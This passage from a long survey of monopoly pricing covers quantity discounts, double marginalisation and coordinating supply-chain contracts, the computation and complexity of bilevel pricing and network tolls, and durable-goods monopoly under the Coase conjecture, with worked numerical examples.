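| Efficiency ratio | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The schedule hardly changes total welfare but distributes it differently. Users with a between 4.67 and 6 buy at the single price but not under the schedule, and only users with a above about 9.2 are better off under it. A firm's largest customers could therefore favour a tariff that harms most of the others.

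Maskin and Riley prove that unit prices fall throughout the schedule under fairly mild conditions on demand and on the spread of types. They also show that if medium-sized users are rare enough, the provider may sell one bundle to a range of them, rather than a different bundle to each type, so that it can charge the largest users more.

The same mathematics applies to quality. In a 1978 model by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen, each customer buys one unit, and customers differ in how much they value quality. Maskin and Riley restate the model by letting q stand for quality instead of quantity. The provider sets the quality of its cheaper versions below the efficient level, because a good cheap version would attract customers who would otherwise buy the expensive one.

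### Menus on a congested link

Shen and Başar (2007), in *Optimal Nonlinear Pricing for a Monopolistic Network Service Provider*, apply these ideas to the network link of the previous section, where user i's benefit is wᵢ·ln(1 + xᵢ) and there is one unit of capacity per user. They let the total charge be any function of usage.

If the provider knows every wᵢ, it picks a flow for each user, charges slightly less than the most that user would pay for it, and sets a prohibitive charge for any other flow. With many identical users, revenue per user approaches w·ln 2, about 0.69w, which is 38.6% more than the 0.5w from the best price per unit. The advantage grows when users differ. If half of them have a w of 4/3 and half 2/3, the provider earns 45.8% more than with the best personal prices per unit, the tariff in Shen and Başar's earlier network model. Compared with those prices, users with a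 high w also get more capacity, and users with a low w get less.

In the 2007 paper, a provider that knows only how common each type is ends up offering a single bundle of almost one unit, at a price that may exclude the lowest types. In the paper's examples with different types, it earns 27% to 41% less than it would with full knowledge.

Much of that loss comes from another assumption. Users in that version don't know each other's types either, and the model limits each user to less than one unit so that the link can't overflow, whoever turns up. *Pricing under information asymmetry for a large population of users* (Shen and Başar, 2010) studies users who do know each other's types, and requires only that average flow stay below one unit. For the users with a w of 4/3 and 2/3, its formulas imply that the provider sells 2 units to each high type and none to the others. The provider then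 earns about 2% less than with full knowledge, against 38% less in the 2007 version, but the low types lose their service because it can't tell users apart.

Users may also have private information about whom they influence. In *Optimal Nonlinear Pricing in Social Networks Under Asymmetric Network Information*, customers know their own local connections, while the firm knows only the network's overall structure. When setting its best price schedule, the firm balances making money from customers who are easily influenced by their neighbours against encouraging customers to use the product themselves.

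### When users can resell

All these tariffs need a barrier to resale. With personal fees of 32 and 8, user 2 could join for 8, buy 12 units at a price of 2 and pass 8 of them to user 1, so the provider would earn 8 instead of 40. With personal prices of 6 and 4, user 2 could buy for both users at 4, and the provider would earn 16, less than the 18 it earns from a single price.

Oi thought that resale explained why two-part tariffs were rarer than their profitability would suggest. A park can enforce one because visitors have to take the rides themselves, and barbers and bowling alleys can do so for the same reason. Maskin and Riley add that quantity discounts are harder to evade than quantity surcharges. A single customer can avoid a surcharge by buying small amounts under several names, but to exploit a discount, several customers have to organise to buy together.

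Some users, however, are resellers by trade. A shop does not use the goods it buys, so its willingness to pay depends on what its customers will pay.

### Two markups in a row

Suppose the provider sells to one retailer, whose customers buy 10 − p units at retail price p. The provider's cost is 2 per unit, and the retailer's only cost is the wholesale price w. The retailer's profit is (p − w)(10 − p), which is highest when p is halfway between w and 10. The retailer therefore orders (10 − w)/2 units.

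Knowing this, the provider maximises (w − 2)(10 − w)/2 and charges 6. The retailer then charges 8 and sells 2 units.

| | Provider and retailer | Merged firm | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail price | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Units sold | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Joint profit | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Welfare | 14 | 24 | 32 |
| Efficiency ratio | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 |

The provider earns 8 and the retailer earns 4, but together they could earn 16 by selling at 6. The retailer doesn't cut its price to 6 because it ignores the provider's markup of 4 on every extra unit, a problem called double marginalisation. A merger between the two monopolists removes one of the markups, which raises their joint profit by 4 and consumer surplus by 6. A third monopolist in the chain would push the retail price to 9 and cut sales to 1 unit.

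Economists usually credit the idea of double marginalization to Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, shows that it is more than a century older. In 1838, Cournot considered two monopolists who sell copper and zinc to makers of brass. Each ignores how its price reduces the other's sales, so a merger would lower the total price. Charles Ellet, an American engineer, reached the same conclusion in 1839 about two companies that each own part of a canal or railway route.

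Cournot's sellers set their prices at the same time. In 1897 Francis Edgeworth had one of them move first, as in the wholesale example. If the provider and retailer in that example instead chose their margins at the same time, the retail price would be 7.33 and joint profit 14.2. With linear demand, the final price is higher when the sellers move in turn, because the leader takes a larger margin, knowing that the follower will partly offset it with a smaller one. Linnemer shows that moving in turn can lower the price when demand is very convex. With a constant elasticity of 3, for example, the final price is 3 times cost if the sellers move together and 2.25 times cost if they move in turn.

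According to Linnemer, Spengler's article contains a numerical example but no proof, and doesn't cite the earlier work. Spengler wrote it to dispute the courts' treatment of the grocery chain A&P and to argue that integration between a supplier and its retailer should not be illegal in itself. Other authors cited the article only 14 times in its first ten years, and the phrase "double marginalization" did not appear in print until the early 1980s.

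### "Centralised" usually means joint profit

Papers on supply chains often compare a decentralised chain with a centralised one, and call a contract "coordinating" if it closes the gap. The centralised firm in these papers maximises the joint profit of supplier and retailer, whereas a planner would also count the final customers' surplus.

In the example, joint profit is 12/16, or 75%, of the centralised level, while welfare is 14/32, or 44%, of the joint optimum. The merged firm would score 100% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The 3/4 that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found for their supplier and retailer is also a ratio of joint profits, and it leaves out customers' surplus because the retail price in their model is fixed. It is therefore not comparable with the efficiency ratio of a provider that sells directly to users.

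### Contracts that restore joint profit

Two firms can earn the merged firm's profit without merging. Each contract below leads the retailer in the example to sell 4 units at a price of 6, and gives the provider a profit of 12 and the retailer a profit of 4. The retailer earns as much as it did with two markups, so it has no reason to refuse.

| Contract | Terms in the example | What the provider must know or observe |
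|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | wholesale price 2, fee 12 | the retailer's profit at a wholesale price of 2 |
| Revenue sharing | wholesale price 0.50, retailer keeps a quarter of revenue | the retailer's actual revenue and its own costs |
| Quantity discount | 8 − 0.75q per unit for q units | the final demand curve |
| Ceiling on the retail price | wholesale price 5, ceiling 6 | the best retail price, and the price the retailer charges |

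The fixed fee is Oi's two-part tariff for a single customer. The retailer buys at the true cost of 2, so it chooses the same price a merged firm would. But if the provider overestimates demand and asks for a fee above 16, the retailer refuses and both earn nothing.

*Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) analyses the second contract. If the retailer keeps a share φ of its revenue and pays φ times the provider's cost for each unit, its profit is φ times joint profit, so the same decisions maximise both. The wholesale price has to be below the provider's cost because the retailer keeps only part of the revenue from each sale and would order too little if it paid the full cost.

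None of these terms depends on demand, so one contract works for retailers in different markets, as long as they don't compete with one another and their own costs are the same. (If a retailer has its own costs, the right wholesale price is φ times the total cost per unit, minus the retailer's cost per unit. This price can be negative.) The provider has to check the retailer's revenue, though, and Cachon and Lariviere think the expense of doing so helps explain why many firms still use a plain wholesale price.

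Cachon and Lariviere's main example is video rental. A shop used to pay about $65 for a tape and collect about $3 per rental, so it needed 22 rentals to break even and stocked too few copies of new films. In 1998 the rental chain Blockbuster agreed to give suppliers a share of its rental income, probably 30% to 45%, and the price of a tape fell to $8. Cachon and Lariviere calculate that a shop that kept half the income would then break even after about six rentals. Blockbuster's share of the rental market rose from 24% in 1997 to 40% in 2002. Other things may also have changed in those years, but Julie Mortimer, whom they cite, estimates that the new contracts raised the whole industry's profit by 7%.

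A quantity discount can give the retailer the same share without the provider inspecting its accounts. Jeuland and Shugan (1983), in *Managing Channel Profits*, derived a schedule that makes the retailer's profit a fixed linear function of joint profit. In the example, the retailer would pay 6.50 per unit for 2 units and 5 per unit for 4. The provider has to know the demand curve to write this schedule because it doesn't collect the retailer's revenue figures. Moorthy (1987), in *Comment—Managing Channel Profits*, replied that coordination does not require a quantity discount, and the other rows of the table support this.

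The ceiling works because, at a wholesale price of 5, the retailer would like to charge 7.50 but the contract limits it to 6. Linnemer cites a related result by Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, that price caps which sellers accept voluntarily are enough to solve Cournot's original problem with complementary goods.

Retailers also face uncertain demand, so a supplier may offer to pay them for each unsold unit. Cachon and Lariviere prove that, when the retail price is fixed, such a buyback contract can produce the same payments as any coordinating revenue-sharing contract, whatever demand turns out to be. This equivalence fails when the retailer also chooses the price, because the refund needed to match the payments then depends on that price.

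Revenue sharing fails when sales depend on effort that the contract can't specify, such as advertising or helpful staff. The retailer pays the whole cost of the effort but keeps only part of the extra revenue, so it does too little. A franchise fee combined with a wholesale price equal to cost avoids this, because the retailer keeps everything it earns from an additional sale.

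## Computing the provider's best price

The joint optimum is much easier to compute than the provider's best price. Welfare is concave in the users' quantities, so any method that keeps moving uphill reaches its peak. Profit can have many peaks as prices vary, so such a method may stop at one that isn't the highest.

### Adjusting a price until demand matches supply

With unlimited supply at a constant marginal cost, the planner's optimal price is simply the marginal cost. The problem is harder when capacity is scarce. Suppose the provider in the running example has only 8 units to sell. Users want 12 units at a price of 2, so at least one user must buy less.

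Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, solve this problem for a whole communication network without a central computer. Each link raises its price when traffic exceeds its capacity and lowers it when capacity is idle. Each user adds up the prices along their route and sends whatever amount is best for them. With a single link of capacity 8, the rule is

new price = old price + γ × (demand − 8),

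where γ is the step size and the price never falls below the marginal cost of 2. If γ is 1/4, the price goes from 2 to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, halving its distance from 4 each time. At 4, user 1 buys 6 units, user 2 buys 2, and the last unit is worth the same to both.

The rule works because it moves downhill on a convex function. The function's value at any price is the users' surplus plus the profit from selling all 8 units at that price, and its slope is capacity minus demand. No allocation of 8 units can produce more welfare than this value. The function equals 40 at a price of 2, 36 at 4 and 40 at 6. Its minimum, 36, is the most welfare a planner can get from 8 units.

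If the step size γ is too large, the price overshoots. With γ equal to 1, it alternates between 2 and 6 forever. Low and Lapsley prove that the method reaches the optimum if γ is less than 2/(L·S·α), where L is the number of links on the longest route, S is the number of users on the busiest link and α is the most that any user's demand changes when the price changes by 1. In the example these are 1, 2 and 1, so the limit is 1. They also prove that a version of the method converges when links and users act on outdated information, as long as the time between updates is bounded.

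Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, split the planner's problem differently. Each user decides how much to pay, and the network divides capacity based only on these payments, in proportion to them on a single link. In the example, user 1 pays 24 and user 2 pays 8, so they get 6 and 2 units, and the price is 32/8 = 4. Neither the network nor the other user needs to know a user's benefit function. Kelly and colleagues prove that such schemes settle at the optimum.

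Both schemes assume that users take the price as given. Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, studies users who realise that their own payments affect the price. In the example, if the provider has already paid for the 8 units, such users would pay only 9.4 and 5.6. They would get 5 and 3 units, and their total benefit would be 51 instead of 52.

None of these methods finds the provider's best price. A provider with 8 units would charge 5, sell 6 and leave 2 idle, because the price that balances supply and demand need not maximize its profit.

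### One price and many users

Raising the price in small steps until profit stops growing can miss the provider's best price. In the running example, this search finds the best price, 5. But if user 2's a is 5 instead of 6, the search stops at a price of 4.75, where profit has a lower peak, and misses the better price of 6.

An exact method is available when every user's demand is linear. Take n users with benefits a·x − x²/2, and sort them by a, which is the highest price each will accept. Between two neighbouring values of a, the same users buy at every price, so profit follows a single quadratic curve. If the k keenest users buy and the average of their a's is ā, profit is

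k·(p − c)·(ā − p).

This peaks halfway between c and ā, where profit is k·(ā − c)²/4. The provider computes this maximum for each k and picks the largest. In the running example, the maximum profit is 16 when k is 1 and ā is 10, and 18 when k is 2 and ā is 8, so the best price is 5, as before.

The provider doesn't have to check that each peak lies in the right interval. If a peak lies too low, the formula leaves out users who would buy at that price, and if it lies too high, the formula counts some users as buying negative amounts. Both errors understate the true profit, so a peak outside its interval can't be wrongly chosen as the best price. The slowest step is sorting the users, which takes a computer about a second for a million of them.

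For other demand curves, the provider can test a grid of prices. If the best price sells Q units, a price lower by δ sells at least as many, so the provider earns at most δ·Q less. This bound holds however many peaks the profit curve has. In the running example, a provider that tests every whole cent loses at most 0.06. The best single price is therefore never hard to compute if the provider knows demand. Grids become impractical when the provider sets many prices at once, since 1,000 candidate prices for each of 10 products make 10³⁰ combinations.

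### Replacing users' choices with conditions

The standard method for larger problems replaces each user's maximisation problem with the conditions that identify its solution, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The bilevel problem then becomes an ordinary optimisation problem in which the computer chooses the prices and quantities together. (Where a user is indifferent, this lets the computer choose the provider's favourite response, as in the optimistic formulation.)

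For a user with benefit a·x − x²/2, the conditions are that x is not negative, that marginal benefit a − x is no higher than the price, and that either x is zero or marginal benefit equals the price. The either-or condition is the awkward one. A modeller can express it with a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

x ≤ M·z and p − (a − x) ≤ M·(1 − z).

If z is 0, the user buys nothing, and the other constraint has no effect as long as M is large enough. If z is 1, marginal benefit equals the price, and the limit on x has no effect.

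Revenue p·x is also awkward because it multiplies two unknowns. But if x is not zero, then p = a − x, so revenue is a·x − x². If x is zero, both expressions are zero. The provider's profit is therefore always

Σ [(aᵢ − c)·xᵢ − xᵢ²].

This function is concave. Welfare is the same expression with xᵢ²/2 in place of xᵢ², so the two objectives are about equally easy to maximise. The provider's problem is harder because of its either-or conditions, which the planner does not need.

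Solvers handle these conditions by branch and bound, first letting every z take any value between 0 and 1. In the running example with M = 10, this gives a profit of 20 at a price of 6, with user 1 buying 4 units and user 2 buying 2. User 2 would not actually buy at that price, but 20 is an upper bound on the profit at any price. The provider could also earn 20 by charging each user a personal price, since the loosened conditions no longer force the users to face the same price.

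The solver then splits the problem in two. The best profit is 16 if user 2 buys nothing and 18 if user 2's marginal benefit equals the price. Both results satisfy all the original conditions, so the maximum profit is the larger one, 18, and the solver has examined three problems to find it. With many users and products, the number of combinations doubles with every either-or condition. The solver saves time by dropping any branch whose upper bound on profit is below the best profit found so far, but in the worst case it has to search every combination.

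Salas proves that the replacement gives the right answer if the user's problem is convex and its constraints meet a technical requirement. Otherwise, the answer can be wrong. In one of his examples, the leader picks x to minimise (x − 1)² + y², and the follower's only option is y = 0, so the leader should pick x = 1. But if the modeller writes the follower's constraint as y² ≤ 0, the optimality conditions have a solution only when x = 0, so the computer returns x = 0.

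A user who must buy all or nothing has no marginal condition. The modeller can instead require that the user's payoff be at least as high as the best one available. This works well when the user has only a few options, but as Salas notes, the best available payoff has no formula in general.

### A constant that is too small or too large

The constant M must be at least as large as any quantity or price gap that could occur at the solution. If M is 4 in the running example, user 1 can't buy more than 4 units, and the solver reports a price of 6 and a profit of 16, with a proof that this is optimal. The proof is correct for the constraints the solver was given, but those constraints exclude the true best price of 5, and the output doesn't show the mistake.

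Large constants cause a different error. Solvers typically accept a value of z within about 0.00001 of a whole number. If M is a million and z is 0.000002, the solver treats z as zero, but the constraint still lets the user buy 2 units. In the running example, the solver can then return a price of 6 and a profit of 20 that depends on purchases user 2 would refuse.

In the pricing game, safe values of M are easy to find, because no user buys more than they would at marginal cost and no sensible price exceeds the highest value of a. Finding them is harder when users have budgets or other constraints, since each constraint adds a multiplier that measures the value of relaxing it, and multipliers have no obvious upper limit. Salas describes how opinion on this has changed. In 2019 Pineda and Morales showed that the common practice of raising M until it seems large enough can fail, and a year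 later Kleinert and colleagues showed that even checking whether a given M is valid is very hard. Many researchers concluded that the method was impractical, but in 2023 Buchheim showed that a computer can find valid values efficiently.

Solvers can also avoid the constant by branching directly on the either-or condition. One branch requires x to be zero, and the other requires marginal benefit to equal the price. According to Salas, nobody has settled which method is better.

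### Why bilevel problems are hard even when everything is linear

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Whether such methods exist is the open question of P versus NP.

Salas, following a 1990 proof by Ben-Ayed and Blair, shows that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both parties' payoffs and constraints are linear. The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to find the subset of a list of numbers with the largest sum that doesn't exceed a limit. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a limit of 10, the best choice is 3 and 6.

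The knapsack problem is hard because each number must be either taken whole or left out. If fractions were allowed, it would be easy to fill the limit exactly. A linear problem for a single decision-maker cannot forbid fractions, but adding a follower makes it possible to penalize them. Suppose the leader chooses a share xᵢ between 0 and 1 of each number, and the follower then makes yᵢ as large as possible, subject to yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ. Then yᵢ is zero when the leader takes all or none of a number, and positive otherwise.

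The leader's payoff is the sum of the shares taken minus a penalty on each yᵢ. Salas proves that a penalty rate above the square of the largest number makes fractions unprofitable, so the rate here could be 37. Taking 3, 6 and a fifth of 5 reaches the limit of 10, but the penalty is 37 × 0.2 = 7.4, which leaves the leader with 2.6 instead of the 9 from taking only 3 and 6. A fast method for linear bilevel problems would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

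This result concerns the worst case over all linear bilevel problems. The pricing game with one price belongs to an easy special class, as the sorting method shows. The next case is a provider that sets a separate price for each product.

### Tolls on the links of a network

Labbé, Marcotte and Savard posed the best-known version of that problem in 1998, in *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing*. A provider owns some of the links in a network and sets a toll on each, while the other links have fixed costs. Each user then takes the cheapest route from their origin to their destination.

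The tolls interact because a user can often avoid several links at once. Suppose the provider owns two links in a row, and the user can go around either one at a cost of 6 or around both at a cost of 8. If the provider priced each link separately, it would charge 6 on each, but the user would then avoid both. The provider can earn at most 8, for example by charging 4 on each link.

Labbé, Marcotte and Savard proved that the general problem is NP-complete, while some special cases are easy. The hard part is choosing which route the user should take. Briest, Hoefer and Krysta (2008) show in *Stackelberg Network Pricing Games* that once the provider fixes a route, a computer can quickly find the tolls that earn the most from it. A large network has too many routes to try each one.

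The problem stays hard even with a single user. *Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate* (Joret, 2008) proves this by building a network from a logic puzzle. Each clause in the puzzle has three statements, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and the task is to make at least one statement in every clause correct. The network has one stretch of road per clause. On each stretch, the user can take one of three toll links, one for each statement, or a toll-free road that costs 2.

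Joret then adds a cheap shortcut between any two toll links whose statements contradict each other, so a user whose route includes both can skip the tolls between them. The provider can earn the full 2 on every stretch only if some route has no contradictory links, and such a route solves the puzzle. Joret proves that getting very close to the highest revenue is NP-hard, but the proof rules out only guarantees above some level that is at least 99.96% of the optimum, so good approximate methods remain possible.

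### Charging the same price on every link

The simplest approximate method charges the same price on every link the provider owns. Briest and colleagues have the provider test a series of prices, each a small percentage ε higher than the last, up to the cost of the cheapest route that avoids its links. For each price, the provider finds the user's cheapest route and calculates the revenue. With steps of 1% and a toll-free route that costs 1,000, this takes about 700 tests.

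They prove that if the provider owns m links, the best of these prices earns at least the optimal revenue divided by (1 + ε)·H, where

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum grows roughly like the natural logarithm of m. It is 2.9 for 10 links, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the earlier example where users demand min(1, 1/p) units. When all the provider's links cost p, the user only has to decide how many of them to use. Each extra link reduces what the user spends on other companies' links. These savings act like marginal benefits, so the user has an ordinary demand curve for the provider's links. Let θⱼ be the highest price at which the user still takes at least j links. If r is the highest revenue the provider can earn from a single price, then j·θⱼ can't exceed r, so θⱼ is at most r/j.

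Even with a different price on every link, the provider can't collect more than the user's total saving. That saving is the area under this demand curve, θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₘ, which is at most r·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

The bound is tight. Suppose the provider owns four links in a row, and the user can avoid each one separately, at costs of 4, 2, 1.33 and 1. The provider earns 8.33 by pricing each link at the cost of avoiding it. With a single price for all links, it sells one link at 4, two at 2, three at 1.33 or all four at 1, and earns 4 in every case. The ratio is 2.08, which equals H for four links.

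Joret reports that an algorithm by Roch, Savard and Marcotte has a better guarantee for a single user who needs a route. It gets within a factor of ½·log₂(m) + 1 of the optimum, which is 2.7 for 10 links and 6.0 for 1,000. The single price, however, works for any purchase the user can plan quickly, such as the cheapest set of links that connects a group of cities.

### Several users and bundles of items

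Briest and colleagues prove that, with k users, a single price earns revenue within a factor of (1 + ε)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k + H) of the best possible. If users send different amounts of traffic, the guarantee weakens to a factor of (1 + ε)·m². This factor doesn't depend on the number of users, which earlier researchers had conjectured was impossible.

A link between network tolls and the pricing of items in a shop shows that nobody is likely to do much better. In the shop problem, each customer wants one particular bundle and buys it if the total price is within their budget. If one customer will pay 6 for bread, another 6 for cheese and a third 8 for both, the shop earns 12 by charging 6 for each and 16 by charging 4 for each. Each budget limits a different sum of prices, and the shop has to decide which customers, if any, to give up.

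Briest and colleagues turn any such shop into a network pricing problem with one user per customer. Earlier work had shown that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee the shop a revenue within a certain power of the logarithm of the number of products and customers, so the same limit applies to the network. For users with different amounts of traffic, they start from customers who each want only one product from a list, and the limit becomes a power of m. For a single user, the best known guarantee when they wrote was within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, and only factors very close to 1 had been ruled out.

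Some special cases can be solved exactly. In one, the follower must buy a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every link of a network. If the nodes form two groups, with links only between the groups, and the provider owns nodes in only one group, Briest and colleagues find the best prices with a standard method for computing the maximum flow through a network. The method raises the price of each of the provider's nodes until any further increase would make the follower drop that node.

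*Solving Stackelberg Vertex Cover on trees using split and join* (2026) studies the same game on trees, which are networks without loops. It also cites a general result by Böhnlein, Kratsch and Schaudt for followers whose own problem is easy to solve. The time needed to find the best prices may then grow explosively with the number of items the provider prices, but not with the size of the rest of the problem. The best prices are therefore much easier to find for five toll links in a network of a million links than for a thousand toll links in the same network.

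### When users also face a hard problem

A delivery firm that plans the shortest tour of its customers faces an NP-hard problem even without tolls. *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025) proves that setting prices for such buyers is harder still. The pricing problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, for more than 50 kinds of buyer, including ones who pack a knapsack, plan a tour or choose where to build facilities.

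The extra level comes from having to check how the buyer will respond. Suppose someone claims that certain prices will earn the provider at least 100. If the buyer's problem is easy, anyone can check the claim by working out what the buyer would do. If it is hard, the checker also has to confirm that the buyer wouldn't prefer some other purchase, and there may be exponentially many to rule out.

Two groups had conjectured this for the knapsack buyer. Grüne and colleagues first prove it for a buyer who solves a logic puzzle, then extend the proof to the other problems at once, using a structure that most well-known NP-complete problems share.

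The method of optimality conditions therefore has no compact equivalent here. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, any formulation of these problems with linear constraints and 0–1 variables must be enormous. Solvers have to add constraints as they go or settle for approximate answers.

### Exact and approximate tolls on congested roads

Worst-case results don't predict how long a realistic problem takes to solve. *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (Anjos and Neto, 2026) measures this for toll roads with congestion. Drivers take the route with the lowest sum of delay and tolls, and the delay on each link rises linearly with its traffic. The number of trips is fixed, but every driver has a toll-free alternative, which limits what the provider can charge.

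A planner who wants to minimise total delay on such a network has a convex problem, and can enforce the solution with an externality charge on each link. For the revenue-maximising provider, Anjos and Neto use a convex function found by the economist Martin Beckmann. Drivers in equilibrium minimise this function, just as Başar and Srikant's users maximise their common function. The minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose value can never exceed the minimum. The two values are equal only when traffic is in equilibrium, so one equation can replace all the either-or conditions. The revenue still contains products of tolls and traffic, which the solver handles by dividing the range of tolls into smaller and smaller pieces.

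They tested 55 problems on two road networks, Sioux Falls and Eastern Massachusetts, the larger of which has 74 nodes. Each problem had 2 to 10 toll links and 4 to 132 origin-destination pairs. With a 30-minute time limit, their method solved 52 problems and an earlier method by Beck, Labbé and Schmidt solved 33. Size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty. The five problems with 132 pairs took 5 to 36 seconds, but one with only 8 pairs and 10 toll links was still unsolved after the solver had examined 3.7 million branches, although the remaining gap was below 1%.

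The earlier method had often found a near-optimal solution but could not prove that it was near-optimal. When it reached its time limit, its upper bound was typically 21% above its best solution, and in one case 111%. Tighter bounds from the other calculations showed that these solutions were within 0.9% of the optimum.

A cap on tolls makes a large difference to both methods.

| Cap on tolls | Solved by Anjos and Neto's method | Average time | Solved by the earlier method | Average time |
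|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard cap | 55 of 55 | 5 s | 41 of 55 | 61 s |
| Standard cap | 52 of 55 | 25 s | 33 of 55 | 206 s |
| No cap | 23 of 55 | 404 s | 8 of 55 | 1,149 s |

The averages are geometric means, adjusted to reduce the influence of very short runs, and count unsolved problems at the full 1,800 seconds. Without a cap, the solver has to search a much wider range of tolls, and its revenue estimates are looser. Of the 31 problems that neither method solved, both found feasible solutions to 21, with average gaps of about 20% for the earlier method and 38% for the new one. The uncapped case is closest to the basic model, in which the provider can charge any price. On the 23 problems that the new method solved under all three settings, removing the cap raised revenue to a median of 2.3 times its level under the tightest cap.

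Anjos and Neto also ran two faster methods that don't guarantee an optimal answer. Both came within 1% of the highest revenue on every problem where that was known, often in seconds. That is probably close enough for a provider, but prices that earn nearly the same revenue can affect users very differently. In the earlier near-tie between prices of 4.83 and 6, a method that stops within 1% of the best profit could return either price.

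## Repeated sales, commitment and unknown demand

The provider in the one-shot game sells once, at a price it cannot change afterwards, and knows how much users will buy at any price. Many real providers sell repeatedly, can change their prices between sales, and can estimate demand only from their own sales.

### Why a durable good gets cheaper

Suppose the units in the running example last for years. At a price of 5, the provider sells 6 units and earns 18. It can then cut the price to 3.50, sell 3 more units and earn another 4.50 without losing any revenue from the first 6. But users who expect the cut will put off buying some of those 6 units, so the provider won't sell them all at 5.

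Backward induction gives the outcome for two periods. Suppose a payoff in the second period counts half as much as one in the first, and each user takes the later price as given, as one of many similar users would. If users buy every unit worth more than v in the first period, the provider's best second price is halfway between 2 and v. A unit worth exactly v must be equally attractive now and later, which makes the first price 2 + 0.75(v − 2). Writing w for v − 2, the provider's total profit is

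0.75w·(12 − 2w) + 0.25w² = 9w − 1.25w².

This is highest at w = 3.6, so v is 5.6.

| | One fixed price | Two periods, no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 4.70, then 3.80 |
| Units sold | 6 | 4.8, then 3.6 |
| Provider's profit | 18 | 16.2 |
| Consumer surplus | 13 | 15.7 |
| Welfare | 31 | 31.9 |

The provider would be better off if it could promise never to cut the price. Welfare is slightly higher because it can't.

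*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) took the argument to its limit. If the provider can change its price very often, users lose little by waiting for the next cut. They refuse any price well above marginal cost, so the provider has to start close to it. This is the Coase conjecture. It implies that a monopolist of a durable good has no monopoly power, and that the market reaches the joint optimum almost immediately.

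*Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) reproduces an equilibrium that Nancy Stokey found for linear demand and a market with no last period. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received one period later, and let s = √(1 − δ). For two groups of identical users with a = 8, who demand 16 − 2p units in total, the provider's opening price in this equilibrium is 2 + 6s/(1 + s), its profit is 36s/(1 + s), and welfare is 18(2 + s)/(1 + s).

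| Discount factor per period | Opening price | Profit | Welfare | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-shot game) | 5.00 | 18.0 | 27.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.49 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 8.6 | 31.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 2.55 | 3.3 | 34.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.9999 | 2.06 | 0.4 | 35.8 | 0.995 |

At an interest rate of 5% a year, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a price change about every ten weeks, and 0.9999 to one about every 17 hours. The provider loses more than four-fifths of its profit even when it can change the price only every ten weeks.

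A fixed last period helps the provider a little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) computes the equilibrium for 200 periods, a discount factor of 0.99, no costs and users' values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The provider opens at a price of 0.115 and earns 0.058. With no last period, it would open at 0.091 and earn 0.045 in Stokey's equilibrium. In a one-shot sale, it would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25.

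### What the proof assumes

Gul and colleagues prove that the opening price falls to marginal cost as the discount factor approaches 1. They assume that no single purchase affects later prices because there are so many users, that all users discount the future equally, that no new users arrive, and that the cost per unit is constant. They also assume stationarity, which means that the set of users who accept a price lower than all earlier ones does not depend on those earlier prices.

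If every user values the good above its cost, stationarity follows from the other assumptions, along with some technical conditions. Suppose two groups of equal size, each counted as one buyer, want one unit each. One group values it at 3 and the other at 1, supply is free and the discount factor is 1/2. A provider that could commit would charge 3 and earn 3. Without commitment, it will charge 1 once the first group has bought. By waiting, a user in the first group would gain 2 a period later, which is worth 1 today, so that user will pay at most 2 today. The provider charges 2 and then 1, and earns 2.5. Welfare is 3.5, compared with 3 under commitment and 4 at the joint optimum. As price changes become more frequent, the opening price in such a market falls to the lowest value, here 1, rather than to cost. Everyone then buys at once, so the outcome is still efficient.

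The running example is less clear-cut, because users value some units at barely more than cost. Gul and colleagues show that there is then a continuum of equilibria with linear demand, and they prove the conjecture only for the stationary ones. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) notes that other equilibria can give the seller nearly the one-shot monopoly profit. In those equilibria, users expect the price to stay high as long as the provider has kept to its expected path. If it cuts the price faster, they expect a collapse and stop buying until the price is near cost, which gives the provider a reason to keep the price up. With frequent price changes, theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether welfare in the running example will be near 40 or near 31.

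The provider's marginal cost matters too. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, shows that if marginal cost rises with the rate of production, the provider eventually produces the efficient total but takes longer than a planner would. Producing a lot at once is expensive, so users have less reason to wait for a lower price.

A small number of buyers can reverse the result. *Durable Good Monopoly*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example based on work by Mark Bagnoli, Stephen Salant and Joseph Swierzbinski. Suppose a good lasts two periods, supply is free and nobody discounts the future. One buyer values each period's use at 10 and another at 4. The provider charges 20 at first, and plans to charge 10 in the second period if the high-value buyer has not yet bought. That buyer gains nothing by waiting, and so buys at once. The provider then sells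 to the other buyer for 4 and earns 24 in total, more than the 20 it could earn by committing to its prices. Welfare also rises from 20 to 24, out of a possible 28, but all of it goes to the provider.

### Leasing, refunds and other ways out

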